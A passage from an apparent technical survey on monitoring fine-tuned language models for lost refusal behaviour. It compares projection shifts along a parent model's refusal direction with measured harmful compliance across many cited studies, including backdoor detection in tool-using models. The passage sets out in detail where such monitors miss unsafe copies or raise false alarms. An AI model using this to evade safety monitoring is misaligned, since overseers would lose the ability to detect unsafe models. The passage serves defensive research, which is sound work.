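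If the provider stores the two models' weights at different precisions, such as 16 bits for the parent and 4 bits for the fine-tuned copy, the shift combines the effects of rounding and training. The provider can check for errors in the procedure by submitting the parent itself as though it were a customer's model. All its shifts should be practically zero.

Fine-tuning can also change the length of the activations. If all of them shrink by 10% without changing direction, the parent's reading of 8 becomes 7.2 and its gap of 6 becomes 5.4. The shrinkage may have little effect on behaviour, however, because most current models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. The provider can correct for the change in length by dividing each projection by the length of its activation, $p(t)/\lVert\mathbf{x}(t)\rVert$, which gives the cosine between the activation and the refusal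 direction.

*RefusalGuard* uses a measure of this kind for several directions. If the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal directions, its formula simplifies to $\lVert\mathbf{B}^\top\mathbf{x}\rVert / \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$. With one direction, this is the absolute value of the projection divided by the activation's length. A monitor should keep the sign, since otherwise readings of −5 and 5 would look the same.

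Dividing by length can also create a false drop. For example, an activation with length 40 and a projection of 8 onto the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.20. If fine-tuning adds a component of length 30 at right angles to both the activation and the refusal direction, the length becomes √(40² + 30²) = 50 and the cosine falls to 0.16, although the projection is still 8. Reporting both the raw and the normalised values is safest. To compare copies of different parents, the provider can also divide by each parent's gap, which turns Model A's shift into −25% and the change in Model B's gap into −50%.

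The total distance the activations have moved is also useful. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this as the distance between the two models' average activations on the same prompts. If Model A's average on harmful prompts moved a distance of 3, half of that movement was along the refusal direction. If it moved 30, only 5% was. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random movement would typically have about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along any given direction. But activations do not vary equally in every direction, so harmless fine-tunes of the same parent provide a better comparison.

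Giving both models the same prompts also shows how the shift varies across prompts. An average shift of −1.5 over 100 harmful prompts could mean that the score fell by about 1.5 on nearly all of them, or that it fell by 6 on 25 and did not change on the rest. The second pattern might appear if the fine-tuned model no longer reacted to one kind of request.

The change in gap is less precise than the harmful shift because it depends on two sets of prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind and a standard deviation of 2 in the shifts, its standard error is √(4/100 + 4/100) = 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the harmful shift. Where the shifts are very uneven, resampling gives a more reliable interval. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests harmful-harmless gaps by resampling the prompts 1,000 times and checking whether the middle 95% of the results excludes zero. A provider comparing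 two models this way should keep each prompt's two readings together when resampling.

### The benign null

Almost any fine-tuning moves the projections somewhat, so the provider needs to know how much movement is normal. The benign null is the spread of monitor scores across model changes known to leave harmful compliance unchanged. A score of 1 would be alarming if these changes never produced scores above 0.3, but not if they often produced scores of 1.5.

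*SilentCall* (2026) uses the same idea to look for hidden triggers in models that operate software tools. Since fine-tuning always moves a model's weights, the study compares each suspect model with a clean one trained by the same recipe on the same data, minus the poisoned half. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from the original than the clean models' had in both sizes tested. Activations separated the poisoned model from the clean one at 8 billion parameters, but only barely at 4 billion.

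*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares fine-tuned models with each other. It varies the share of harmful content in a training set of 6,000 examples and uses a model trained only on correct advice, rather than the unmodified original, as its main reference. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

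A company that sells fine-tuning can rarely train a clean twin of a customer's model, because it doesn't know which examples to leave out. But it can build a set of reference copies for each parent model in advance.

Near-lossless copies are the easiest to make. The provider can round the parent's weights to 8 bits, which barely changed the overall harmful rate in Kaya's tests. These copies show how much the score varies from numerical causes alone, but not how much ordinary fine-tuning changes it.

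For that, the provider needs harmless fine-tunes that resemble its customers' jobs. They should cover different tasks and languages, small and large datasets, a range of learning rates, and both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation. Training on the same data with several random seeds shows how much the score varies between otherwise identical runs. The provider should keep the harmless fine-tunes separate from the near-lossless copies. If 20 near-lossless copies score below 0.1 and 20 harmless fine-tunes score between 0.2 and 1.5, pooling them makes a score of 1.2 look rarer than it is among fine-tuned models.

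Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *DataShield* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca data raised the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, from 11.00% to 61.75%. With Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, the rate reached 80.50%. If the provider included fine-tuned models like these in the null, the monitor would treat the change it is supposed to detect as normal.

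The provider therefore has to measure each reference copy's compliance, and the result can depend on the benchmark. *DataShield* reports that training the same model on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised its compliance rate on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 26.25% but lowered it on HEx-PHI from 7.93% to 5.17%. The provider should use the same benchmark to choose which copies belong in the null and to calibrate the monitor.

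It is better to admit a copy only if the whole confidence interval for its change in compliance lies within a set tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, than to admit it because the change is not statistically significant. A small test will seldom detect a significant change. The tolerance rule needs a large test. If the parent and the copy disagreed as often as Kaya's two versions of Qwen2.5 3B, the margin of error would fall below 2 points only with more than 1,700 requests. Even then, the copy would pass only if the measured change were close to zero.

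The provider must also not choose reference copies by their projections. *DataShield* ranks training examples by how far their replies lie along a "compliance direction" computed from harmful and refusing answers to harmful prompts. After training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 0.75% on DirectHarm4. Despite their low attack success rate, such copies would probably have unrepresentative shifts, because the ranking selected their data by a quantity closely related to the monitor's score. A threshold based on them would flag too many ordinary customers. The section on alarm thresholds explains how to derive a threshold from the null.

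### Whether the parent's direction still applies

The projection shift and the gap both rely on the parent's refusal direction, so they could mislead if fine-tuning moves the copy's refusal mechanism to a different direction. Recomputing the direction in the copy is a way to check, but a cosine below 1 with the parent's direction doesn't by itself show a move, because sampling error alone can lower it. Joad and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.96 between small-sample directions and the large-sample one. At that level of error, two small-sample estimates from the same model would have a cosine of about 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 with each other if their errors were independent. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.82.

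Using the same extraction prompts for both models should remove part of this error, because the prompts' quirks affect both models' directions. The provider can estimate the rest by resampling the prompts used on the parent. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) does this layer by layer for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which makes sense because a direction may be less stable at some layers than at others.

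#### Drift during instruction tuning

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* reports the most direct measurements of the refusal direction's drift under ordinary training. The researchers trained low-rank adapters for Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. After each epoch, they recomputed the refusal direction at the last prompt token in every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction.

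The refusal direction drifted in all three models and changed most in the first epoch. In the Llama models the drift tended to grow with depth, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the last ones. A diagram in the paper illustrates the drift with cosines of 0.75 after one epoch and 0.70 after ten, but doesn't specify a model or layer. If the difference in means kept the same length, a cosine of 0.70 would shrink the gap between the means along the parent's direction by 30%.

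To test whether the drift contributes to the loss of safety, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective and called the method ProCon. In simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{reply tokens}} \bigl|\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_P\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{now}} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}_P\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{start}}\,\bigr|.$$

The quantity between the bars is a projection shift along the parent's fixed direction, so ProCon discourages the kind of change that the monitor measures. However, ProCon does this on the replies in the training data, whereas the monitor measures the shift just before the model replies to a harmful request.

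The table gives average attack success rates. "Constant" means a mild penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2). "Warm-up" means a strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) for the first epochs, followed by ordinary training. The last column shows results for the warm-up version with 1,000 safety examples added.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | Constant | Warm-up | Warm-up and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
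| Llama-2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The penalty also kept the recomputed directions closer to the originals, and they drifted least in the version with warm-up and safety data. Accuracy on the reasoning task hardly changed. For Llama-2 it was 66.0% without the penalty and between 66.2% and 67.0% with it. These results make it more plausible that movement along the parent's direction contributes to the loss of refusals.

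These results don't show that a given amount of drift implies a given amount of compliance. The constant penalty lowered Llama-3's rate by less than 9 points. Safety data without a penalty lowered Llama-2's rate from 61.2% to 35.3%, so some of the improvement in the last column presumably comes from the data. A penalty on activations may also help just by making the model change less overall. Penalising movement along a random direction would test that explanation.

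The attack success rate here relies on the crude refusal-phrase matching described earlier and averages results from two sets of direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o also scored the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. After ordinary training, Llama-2's score rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on direct AdvBench requests, but from 1.01 to 4.29 on one set of jailbreaks. A monitor that reads direct requests might therefore register a modest change in a model that has become far more vulnerable to jailbreaks. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into the training data, the constant penalty lowered the average score only from 3.76 to 3.63.

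#### Activations that leave the region, and a region that moves

*RefusalGuard* represents refusal as a cone, the set of all positive combinations of several directions. Its anchored analysis keeps the parent's cone fixed and measures how far the copy's activations on harmful prompts have moved away from it, as the projection shift does for one direction. Its comparative analysis extracts a new cone from the copy and compares it with the parent's using a drift score, which is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. If each set has only one direction, the score is 1 minus the absolute cosine between them.

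Either change can lower the projection. If the region stays in place and the activations leave it, the copy presumably reacts less to harmful requests. If the region and the activations move together, the copy may still refuse normally, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri) reports both changes at once in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the model on ten harmful examples, using either low-rank adapters or a method that edits activations and leaves the weights frozen. As training progressed, the activations aligned less with the parent's cone, their projection onto it shrank, the cone itself drifted, and the attack success rate rose. After training with adapters, the rate was between 69% and 75% on three benchmarks.

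All these quantities changed steadily during training, so their agreement is weak evidence that one causes another. The defence provides better evidence, because it penalises only the part of each activation edit that lies in the space of the refusal directions. With this penalty, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.85%, compared with 70.5% for the adapters. The training method also differs between the two, but the model trained with the frozen-weight method and no penalty also became less safe. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems was lower with the penalty, at 67.0% compared with 76.0% for the adapters.

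*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a similarly large rotation after harmful training. Harmfulness-related directions turned by an average of 54.4° from those of the original model, or 20.4° with a defence that did not directly constrain the angles. Before the harmful training, the five models' probability of opening a reply with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. Afterwards it ranged from 0.03 to 0.07 without the defence and from 0.34 to 0.77 with it. The cosine of 54.4° is 0.58, so if the length of the difference in means did not change, a model that had almost stopped refusing would still have about 58% of its original gap.

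Older directions don't always disappear, however. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* trained models to have several refusal directions and tested whether directions found at various stages of training were still present at the end. Seven or eight per model still had significantly higher projections on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Only four to six of the directions lowered compliance below 80% when added one at a time to activations on harmless prompts. A direction can thus keep a clear gap between harmful and harmless prompts but influence refusal less than the gap suggests.

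#### Transfer between related models

Researchers can test a refusal direction from one model by removing it from another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took directions from three related models: the base Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training; a version with supervised fine-tuning only; and Meta's finished chat model. They removed each direction in turn from the chat model and gave it 100 harmful requests each time.

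| Direction removed from the chat model | Refusal rate | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – |
| Its own | 1% | 99% |
| The supervised model's | 36% | 63% |
| The base model's | 95% | 3% |

The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the other two and almost no effect on the chat model's refusals. The supervised model's direction worked much better, although the supervised and chat models were trained separately from the same base. But it still left 36% of requests refused, compared with 1% for the chat model's own direction.

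A customer's fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than turning a base model into a chat model does. The base model also refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its difference in means may have had little to do with refusal. For both reasons, the near-total failure of the base direction can't be used to estimate how well a chat model's direction would work on a customer's copy. It does show that models with the same architecture and a shared training history do not necessarily share a refusal direction.

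Even the supervised model's own direction was only weakly linked to refusal. Removing it lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 79%, for an $L$ of 20%. If a provider used such a model as the parent, projection onto this direction would be a doubtful basis for a monitor from the start.

#### Old features on new inputs

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing directions and changes which inputs activate them. The paper tests this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionaries held 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time.

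Dictionaries trained on base models still described the chat models' activations well, with an accuracy loss of about 7–9%. But on tokens where the two models' activations diverged, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. In Gemma 2 2B, only 5 of the 64 features most selective for harmful instructions in the chat model were also among the base model's top 64.

They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each set of 64 features. The direction rebuilt from the chat model's features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, compared with 0.34 for the direction rebuilt from the base model's features. Removing the chat-model version cut the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, much as removing the real direction did. Removing the base-model version left about 70% of replies safe.

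The cosine similarity between two refusal directions is an unreliable guide to how similar their effects will be. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the real refusal direction was almost as effective as removing the real one, although adding it to harmless prompts caused refusals only about half the time. In Labunets's comparison of OLMo-2 checkpoints, by contrast, closely matched directions had very different effects.

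The study also compares base models with chat models, not chat models with customers' fine-tuned copies. Base models have no chat template, so the researchers took their activations at the line break after the instruction, and took the chat models' activations at the end of the template. Some of the difference between the base and chat models may come from this difference in format. Still, if customers' fine-tuning changes a model the way chat training does, the parent's direction will remain a real feature of the copy's activations, but different requests may activate it.

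Together, these studies support using the parent's direction for the main score and the recomputed direction for diagnosis. The parent's direction is fixed, so it gives every copy the same scale, which calibration requires. A recomputed direction can look normal even in a copy that no longer refuses. The study of sequential fine-tuning with replayed examples also found that a high cosine does not guarantee low compliance.

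### When the parent is unsafe

All the comparisons with the parent measure change, so their value depends on how safe the parent was. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Qwen2 7B had an average attack success rate of 18.9% before the researchers trained it, about three times that of the two Llama models. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen2 with no shift would most likely also have a rate near 19%. If a customer uploads a parent that somebody has already trained to answer everything, a fine-tuned copy can match that parent exactly and still comply with every harmful request.

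The same problem can build up over several rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose the alarm sounds at a drop of 1, and a customer fine-tunes a model five times, with a drop of 0.6 each time. If the provider compares each version with the one before, the alarm never sounds, although the total drop is 3. The provider should compare every version with the original safety-trained model. It should first measure that model's harmful compliance directly, because a small shift from an unsafe parent does not show that the fine-tuned model is safe.

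## How closely projection shifts track harmful compliance

Once a provider has fixed its prompts, layer, token position and comparison with the parent, it can score every copy, but it still needs to know how well the score predicts compliance. Published correlations between projections and behaviour range from above 0.9 down to values that chance could produce, but some studies compare prompts within one model, while others compare system prompts, checkpoints of one training run, or models trained in different ways. The monitor depends on the comparison between models, because the provider gives many copies the same prompts to find out which comply more.

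The evidence is strongest for comparisons between prompts within one model, where a higher projection goes with firmer refusal. It is suggestive for system prompts and hard to interpret for checkpoints. No study has established a general link between projection shifts and harmful compliance across differently trained models, and there are clear counterexamples.

### Why one correlation does not imply another

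Suppose a model refuses a request when the request's projection is above some cut-off and complies when it is below. The table gives invented projections for the same five harmful requests in a parent model and two copies of it.

| Model | Projections | Cut-off | Mean projection | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Copy E | −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
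| Copy F | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 of 5 |

Within each model, the projection perfectly separates answered requests from refused ones, but it ranks the three models by compliance no better than chance. Copy E has half the parent's mean projection but the same compliance, while copy F has the same mean projection as the parent but twice the compliance. Pooling all 15 cases gives an AUROC of 0.84, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the projection works well.

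### Prompts within one model

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, took harmless requests that a model wrongly refused and measured how much of the refusal direction they had to remove from each request's activation before the model stopped refusing. They subtracted $\gamma\mathbf{r}$ at one middle layer, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the difference in means, and raised $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 until GPT-4o judged the reply compliant. Requests with larger projections needed a larger $\gamma$, with a correlation of 0.63.

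A single cut-off would produce this kind of relation. If the model refuses whenever the projection $p$ is above $c$, then removing $\gamma\mathbf{r}$ lowers the projection by $\gamma\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$, and the smallest removal that ends the refusal is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{p - c}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.$$

This is a straight line in $p$. If every request had the same cut-off, the correlation would be close to 1, lowered only by the rounding of $\gamma$ to the nearest step. A correlation of 0.63 means the line accounts for about 40% of the variation (0.63²), so the effective cut-off must differ a good deal between requests.

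Dabas and colleagues also found a plane that perfectly separated the refused requests from the answered ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because a plane in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any set of 4,097 points, whatever their labels.

The requests were harmless, and refusing them can rely on partly different directions from refusing harmful ones. But the result agrees with the earlier finding that activations at the last template token cluster by whether the model refuses the request, even when the request is harmful and the model answers it. Together with the removal and addition experiments, this is fairly good evidence that the projection is related to which requests a given model will refuse, though nobody has shown that the relation is tight enough to predict individual replies.

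### System prompts

The main evidence on system prompts comes from a study that held the model and the attack fixed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for 50 AdvBench requests, then tested them without a persona and with each of five system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as open, conscientious or anxious. None of the prompts mentioned safety. For Llama-2 7B under LAA, an attack that uses the model's token probabilities to search for a suffix, the attack success rate rose from 2% without a persona to 58% with the conscientious one.

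Park and colleagues analyzed activations from the larger Llama-2 13B, where attack success rates ranged from 6% to 38%. The six conditions and 50 requests gave 300 examples, of which about 56 were successful jailbreaks. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from the activation at the last input token, and used its weights as an axis. Across the six conditions, the average projection onto this axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rate.

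There are several reasons not to apply this figure to a monitor. It rests on only six points, and a standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 runs from 0.54 to 0.99. The axis also comes from jailbreak outcomes, with higher values meaning more success, whereas the refusal directions used here are differences in means between harmful and harmless prompts and need no replies. The activations almost certainly carry information about which system prompt is in use, so a regression trained on outcomes can learn which personas go with more successes. The average for each persona will then follow its success rate even if the axis has little to do with refusal.

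Cross-validation, which tests the regression on examples left out of training, only partly guards against this. Each request appears six times, once per condition, and ordinary stratified folds do not keep the six versions in the same fold. The same request, and every persona, can therefore appear in both the training and test data.

Park and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a provider needs, using new system prompts. These were 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a philosophy tutor or a performance engineer. The attack success rate under these prompts ranged from 4% to 64%. The axis trained on the personalities still separated successful from failed jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the correlation between average projection and attack success rate fell to 0.61 (95% interval about 0.14 to 0.86). When they trained and tested an axis on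 the role prompts, the correlation was 0.85, which suggests that part of each axis is specific to the style of its system prompts.

So projection shifts and harmful compliance are probably linked across system prompts, at least for this attack on Llama-2. The link may not extend to the direct requests that suit the monitor best. Without a jailbreak, the harmful requests had a 0% success rate in every condition. A system prompt could therefore move the projection a lot without changing compliance with direct requests, because the model was too far from complying for the movement to matter.

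The effect of a system prompt also varies between models. Under LAA, the conscientious persona raised Llama-2 7B's rate by 56 points, left Llama-2 13B's at 14% and lowered Llama-3 8B's from 88% to 76%. A provider that measures how a customer's system prompt affects one parent model therefore can't assume the same effect on another.

### Checkpoints of one run

Checkpoints from a single training run are a weak test of the monitor, even if the provider measures the projection and the compliance rate at many of them. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, as the projection and the attack success rate did in *RefusalGuard*. If the projection falls and compliance rises at each of ten checkpoints, their rank correlation is −1, but so is the rank correlation between the projection and the number of training steps.

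Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so there are fewer independent observations than checkpoints. Suppose a provider collects ten checkpoints from each of six runs, and checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.9. The 60 checkpoints then provide about as much information as seven independent ones, since 60/(1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 6.6.

Runs in which compliance both rises and falls make a better test, because a score that only reflected the amount of training would keep rising even when compliance fell. In one run in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Mistral's attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 72.9% over two tasks and then fell to 57.9% after a third.

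*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a run with even larger changes in both directions. The run trained Mistral 7B, a base model without chat training, with a defence called R2D2. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, repeatedly improves the suffixes with GCG, the automated search described earlier, and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. At each of five checkpoints, the researchers searched again for the layer and token position whose direction best controlled refusal. They rejected candidates whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much. The attack success rates below come from one fixed set of attacks, and the refusal rates come from safe XSTest prompts.

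| Training step | Attack success rate | Safe prompts refused | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 0 |

The model refused everything at first, then became both more useful and easier to attack. Meanwhile, the best place to control refusal moved from layer 24 to the first layer. Lan and colleagues note that directions in late layers can still separate harmful prompts from safe ones after this shift, although they no longer control refusal as cleanly. A monitor fixed at layer 24 might therefore still show a clear gap between harmful and safe prompts, even though that layer now matters less for controlling refusal.

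Most of the change in behaviour came between steps 250 and 500, while the best layer and token position stayed the same and the score used to rank directions fell only from 1.13 to 1.07. At step 500, removing the chosen direction cut the attack success rate from 25% to 0.3%. Removing three directions at that layer instead of one made the model refuse 96.8% of the safe prompts. Arditi and colleagues had found instead that models refuse less without the direction. A lower projection at such a layer therefore need not mean weaker refusal.

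By step 500, the refusal-related directions had rotated by up to 53° in a model given ordinary fine-tuning on everyday conversations, and by up to 43° in the R2D2 run. The ordinary model had an attack success rate of 58%. Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of rotation does not explain robustness, but an alarm that treated more rotation as worse would have ranked these two models correctly. The move to another layer is therefore better evidence against a fixed monitor than this comparison is.

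The choice of attack also affects how strongly a score appears to correlate with harmful compliance. When the researchers reran GCG against each checkpoint, the rate was 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500, instead of 3.5% and 25.0%. All these results come from a single base model and training seed, and few customers would train a model in this way. They show that the relation between the measurements and behaviour can change within a run, but not how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

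### Differently trained models

The strongest correlations between projection shift and behavior across fine-tuned models are for traits other than refusal. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that produced these traits to different degrees, and measured how far each model's average activation just before the reply moved along each direction. The correlation between this shift and how strongly the model showed the trait ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

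This supports the general idea behind the monitor, but traits also correlated with shifts along the directions for other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the relation reflects a broader change in the models. The researchers had chosen many of the datasets to produce strong traits. An ordinary customer's data would usually cause smaller differences, which are harder to rank.

#### Sequential fine-tuning with replay

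The most informative comparison for refusal is in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on three harmless tasks in sequence: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They used low-rank adapters and 5,000 examples per task, and they tried all six task orders. Each final model received 240 direct HarmBench requests, and the HarmBench classifier judged the replies.

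Every training order made both models less safe. The average attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and it was highest when the science questions came last. When Llama was trained on those questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4% after that stage.

The researchers then compared ways to prevent this. They mixed 500 extra prompts into the training data for each task, 350 harmful and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking. Supervised replay trained the model to write a prepared refusal to each harmful prompt and a prepared answer to each harmless one. Distillation trained it to match the parent's token scores, called logits, on the same material. A third method combined the two. The table gives averages over three task orders. The cosine and length ratio compare each copy's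 recomputed difference in means with the parent's. The gap kept is the cosine multiplied by the length ratio. The previous section showed that this product is the share of the harmful-harmless gap that remains along the parent's direction. It is approximate here because it is calculated from averages.

| Model and method | Cosine | Length ratio | Gap kept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
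| Mistral, parent | 1.000 | 1.00 | 100% | 52.1% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 0.72 | 53% | 69.6% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 0.84 | 61% | 1.0% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 1.01 | 99% | 46.7% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 0.99 | 95% | 7.1% |
| Llama, parent | 1.000 | 1.00 | 100% | 5.8% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 0.88 | 78% | 38.3% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 0.91 | 75% | 1.2% |
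| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 1.01 | 100% | 4.9% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.00 | 99% | 1.4% |

The contrast is clearest in Mistral, where the direction rotated by almost the same amount in the copy trained on the tasks alone and the copy trained with supervised replay. The tasks-only copy complied with 69.6% of the requests, and the replay copy complied with 1.0%. On Llama, the replay copy kept slightly less of its gap than the tasks-only copy, although the replay copy was far safer.

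Based on these results, a monitor would raise more false alarms than it would miss harmful changes. For example, a monitor that flags any copy losing over 15% of its gap would, in both models, correctly flag the copy trained on tasks alone and wrongly flag the copy with supervised replay. It would pass the other two copies, neither of which complied more than its parent. Mistral with distillation kept a cosine of 0.976 and still answered 46.7% of the harmful requests, but its parent was already unsafe and answered about as many, so the monitor would not have missed a change.

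Part of the reduced gap may come from over-refusal. The harmless prompts in the extraction set were safe XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mistral refused 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts before training and 28.0% after supervised replay. If the activations for newly refused prompts moved towards those for harmful prompts, the gap would shrink. A provider could check this by adding plainly harmless prompts, which the copy would presumably still answer.

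The study also does not report projection shifts on harmful prompts. In the safer copies, the average projection for harmful prompts could have risen while the average for harmless prompts rose more, and the cosine, the length and the gap would not show this. The results are therefore strong evidence against ranking copies by the cosine or the gap alone, but less direct evidence against ranking them by the shift.

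On Llama, removing each copy's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay, although the replay copy's direction still separated the harmful and harmless extraction prompts. The 6% figure was stable across three training seeds. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, removal eliminated 59% of refusals after distillation and 15% after supervised replay. Each test used 60 harmful prompts and only one layer, so a direction at another layer might still have controlled the remaining refusals.

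#### Small changes to the weights

Kaya compared projection shifts with compliance across many versions of one model. Some versions were quantized and others had artificial errors added, but none were fine-tuned. The artificial errors were about the size of the rounding error from 4-bit quantization. They included random noise and the rounding error itself after it was reversed in sign, shuffled, halved, or doubled. Kaya measured each version's shift along the original model's refusal direction, at the point where the model starts writing.

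In Qwen2.5 3B, the projection behaved as expected when only the size and sign of the rounding error were varied. With a compliant opening prefilled, the projection shifted by +0.13 with the error's sign reversed, −0.36 at half the error, −0.80 at the full error and −2.16 at twice the error. Harmful compliance rose steadily as the error was scaled up.

The relation was much weaker across different kinds of change. Over 15 versions of Qwen2.5 3B, the rank correlation between projection shift and change in compliance was −0.44, which could easily be chance (p = 0.10). One version with random noise shifted by −0.66 and one in another 4-bit format by −0.61, both close to the ordinary 4-bit version's −0.80, but neither complied more than the original.

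The same weights also gave a larger projection shift in a setting where compliance did not measurably change. When the ordinary 4-bit Qwen received jailbreak prompts with no prefilled reply, its projection fell by 1.42. Its compliance fell by 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

For Llama 3.2 3B on jailbreak prompts, the correlation between projection shift and harmful compliance over 14 versions was −0.54 (p = 0.047). The 4-bit version complied less and its projection was 0.13 higher, as expected. But the version with twice the rounding error had the largest fall in compliance, and its projection fell by 0.33 instead of rising.

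The intervals around both correlations are wide, from about −0.8 to roughly zero, so a moderately strong link remains possible. Noise in the compliance rates also weakens any correlation. If the true changes in compliance have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + e^2}}.$$

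If $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points and $e$ is 1.8, which is about the error in Kaya's main comparison, the factor is 0.86, so a perfect link would appear as a correlation of 0.86 on average. Noise of that size would not reduce a perfect link to the correlations that Kaya found. The individual versions with similar shifts but different behaviour are also a problem for a monitor that needs to detect small losses of safety.

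#### Models trained to classify harm

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models, which screen text for harm, on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured how far the activations moved within a set of 32 safety-related directions. WildGuard's activations moved the least, at 17, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's activations moved 46, and its refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%.

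This is weak evidence, since each rate comes from 20 prompts and keyword matching. WildGuard, for example, went from seven refusals to one. Distances are also not on a common scale across models with different architectures. Hossain and colleagues argue that the separation between harmful and harmless activations predicts safety better than distance does, but WildGuard's Fisher score, their measure of separation, rose slightly while its refusals fell.

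### How the link breaks

In Llama with supervised replay, most refusals seem to depend on something other than the extracted direction. Suppose a model refuses when $p + q$ is above 6, where $p$ is the projection onto the monitored direction and $q$ is the projection onto another. The parent has $p = 8$ and $q = 0$. A fine-tuned copy with $p = 3$ and $q = 6$ still refuses, although its projection onto the monitored direction has fallen by 5. A copy with $p = 8$ and $q = -3$ complies, although that projection is unchanged. The second direction might represent a persona or a habit of following instructions, and fine-tuning could change it without affecting the first.

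Rotation of the refusal direction can make projection shifts a poor guide to harmful compliance, even when a single direction still controls refusal. Later layers may learn to respond to the rotated direction, so that the model refuses as before while its projection onto the old direction falls. In the Mistral copies with supervised replay, the difference in means rotated by about 44°. These copies kept 84% of the parent's gap along their own direction and 61% along the parent's. However, removing the new direction eliminated only 19% of their refusals, so rotation is at best part of the explanation for these copies.

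Compliance may also respond to the projection in a curve. As an illustration, let the probability of complying with a request be

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2(p-4)}}.$$

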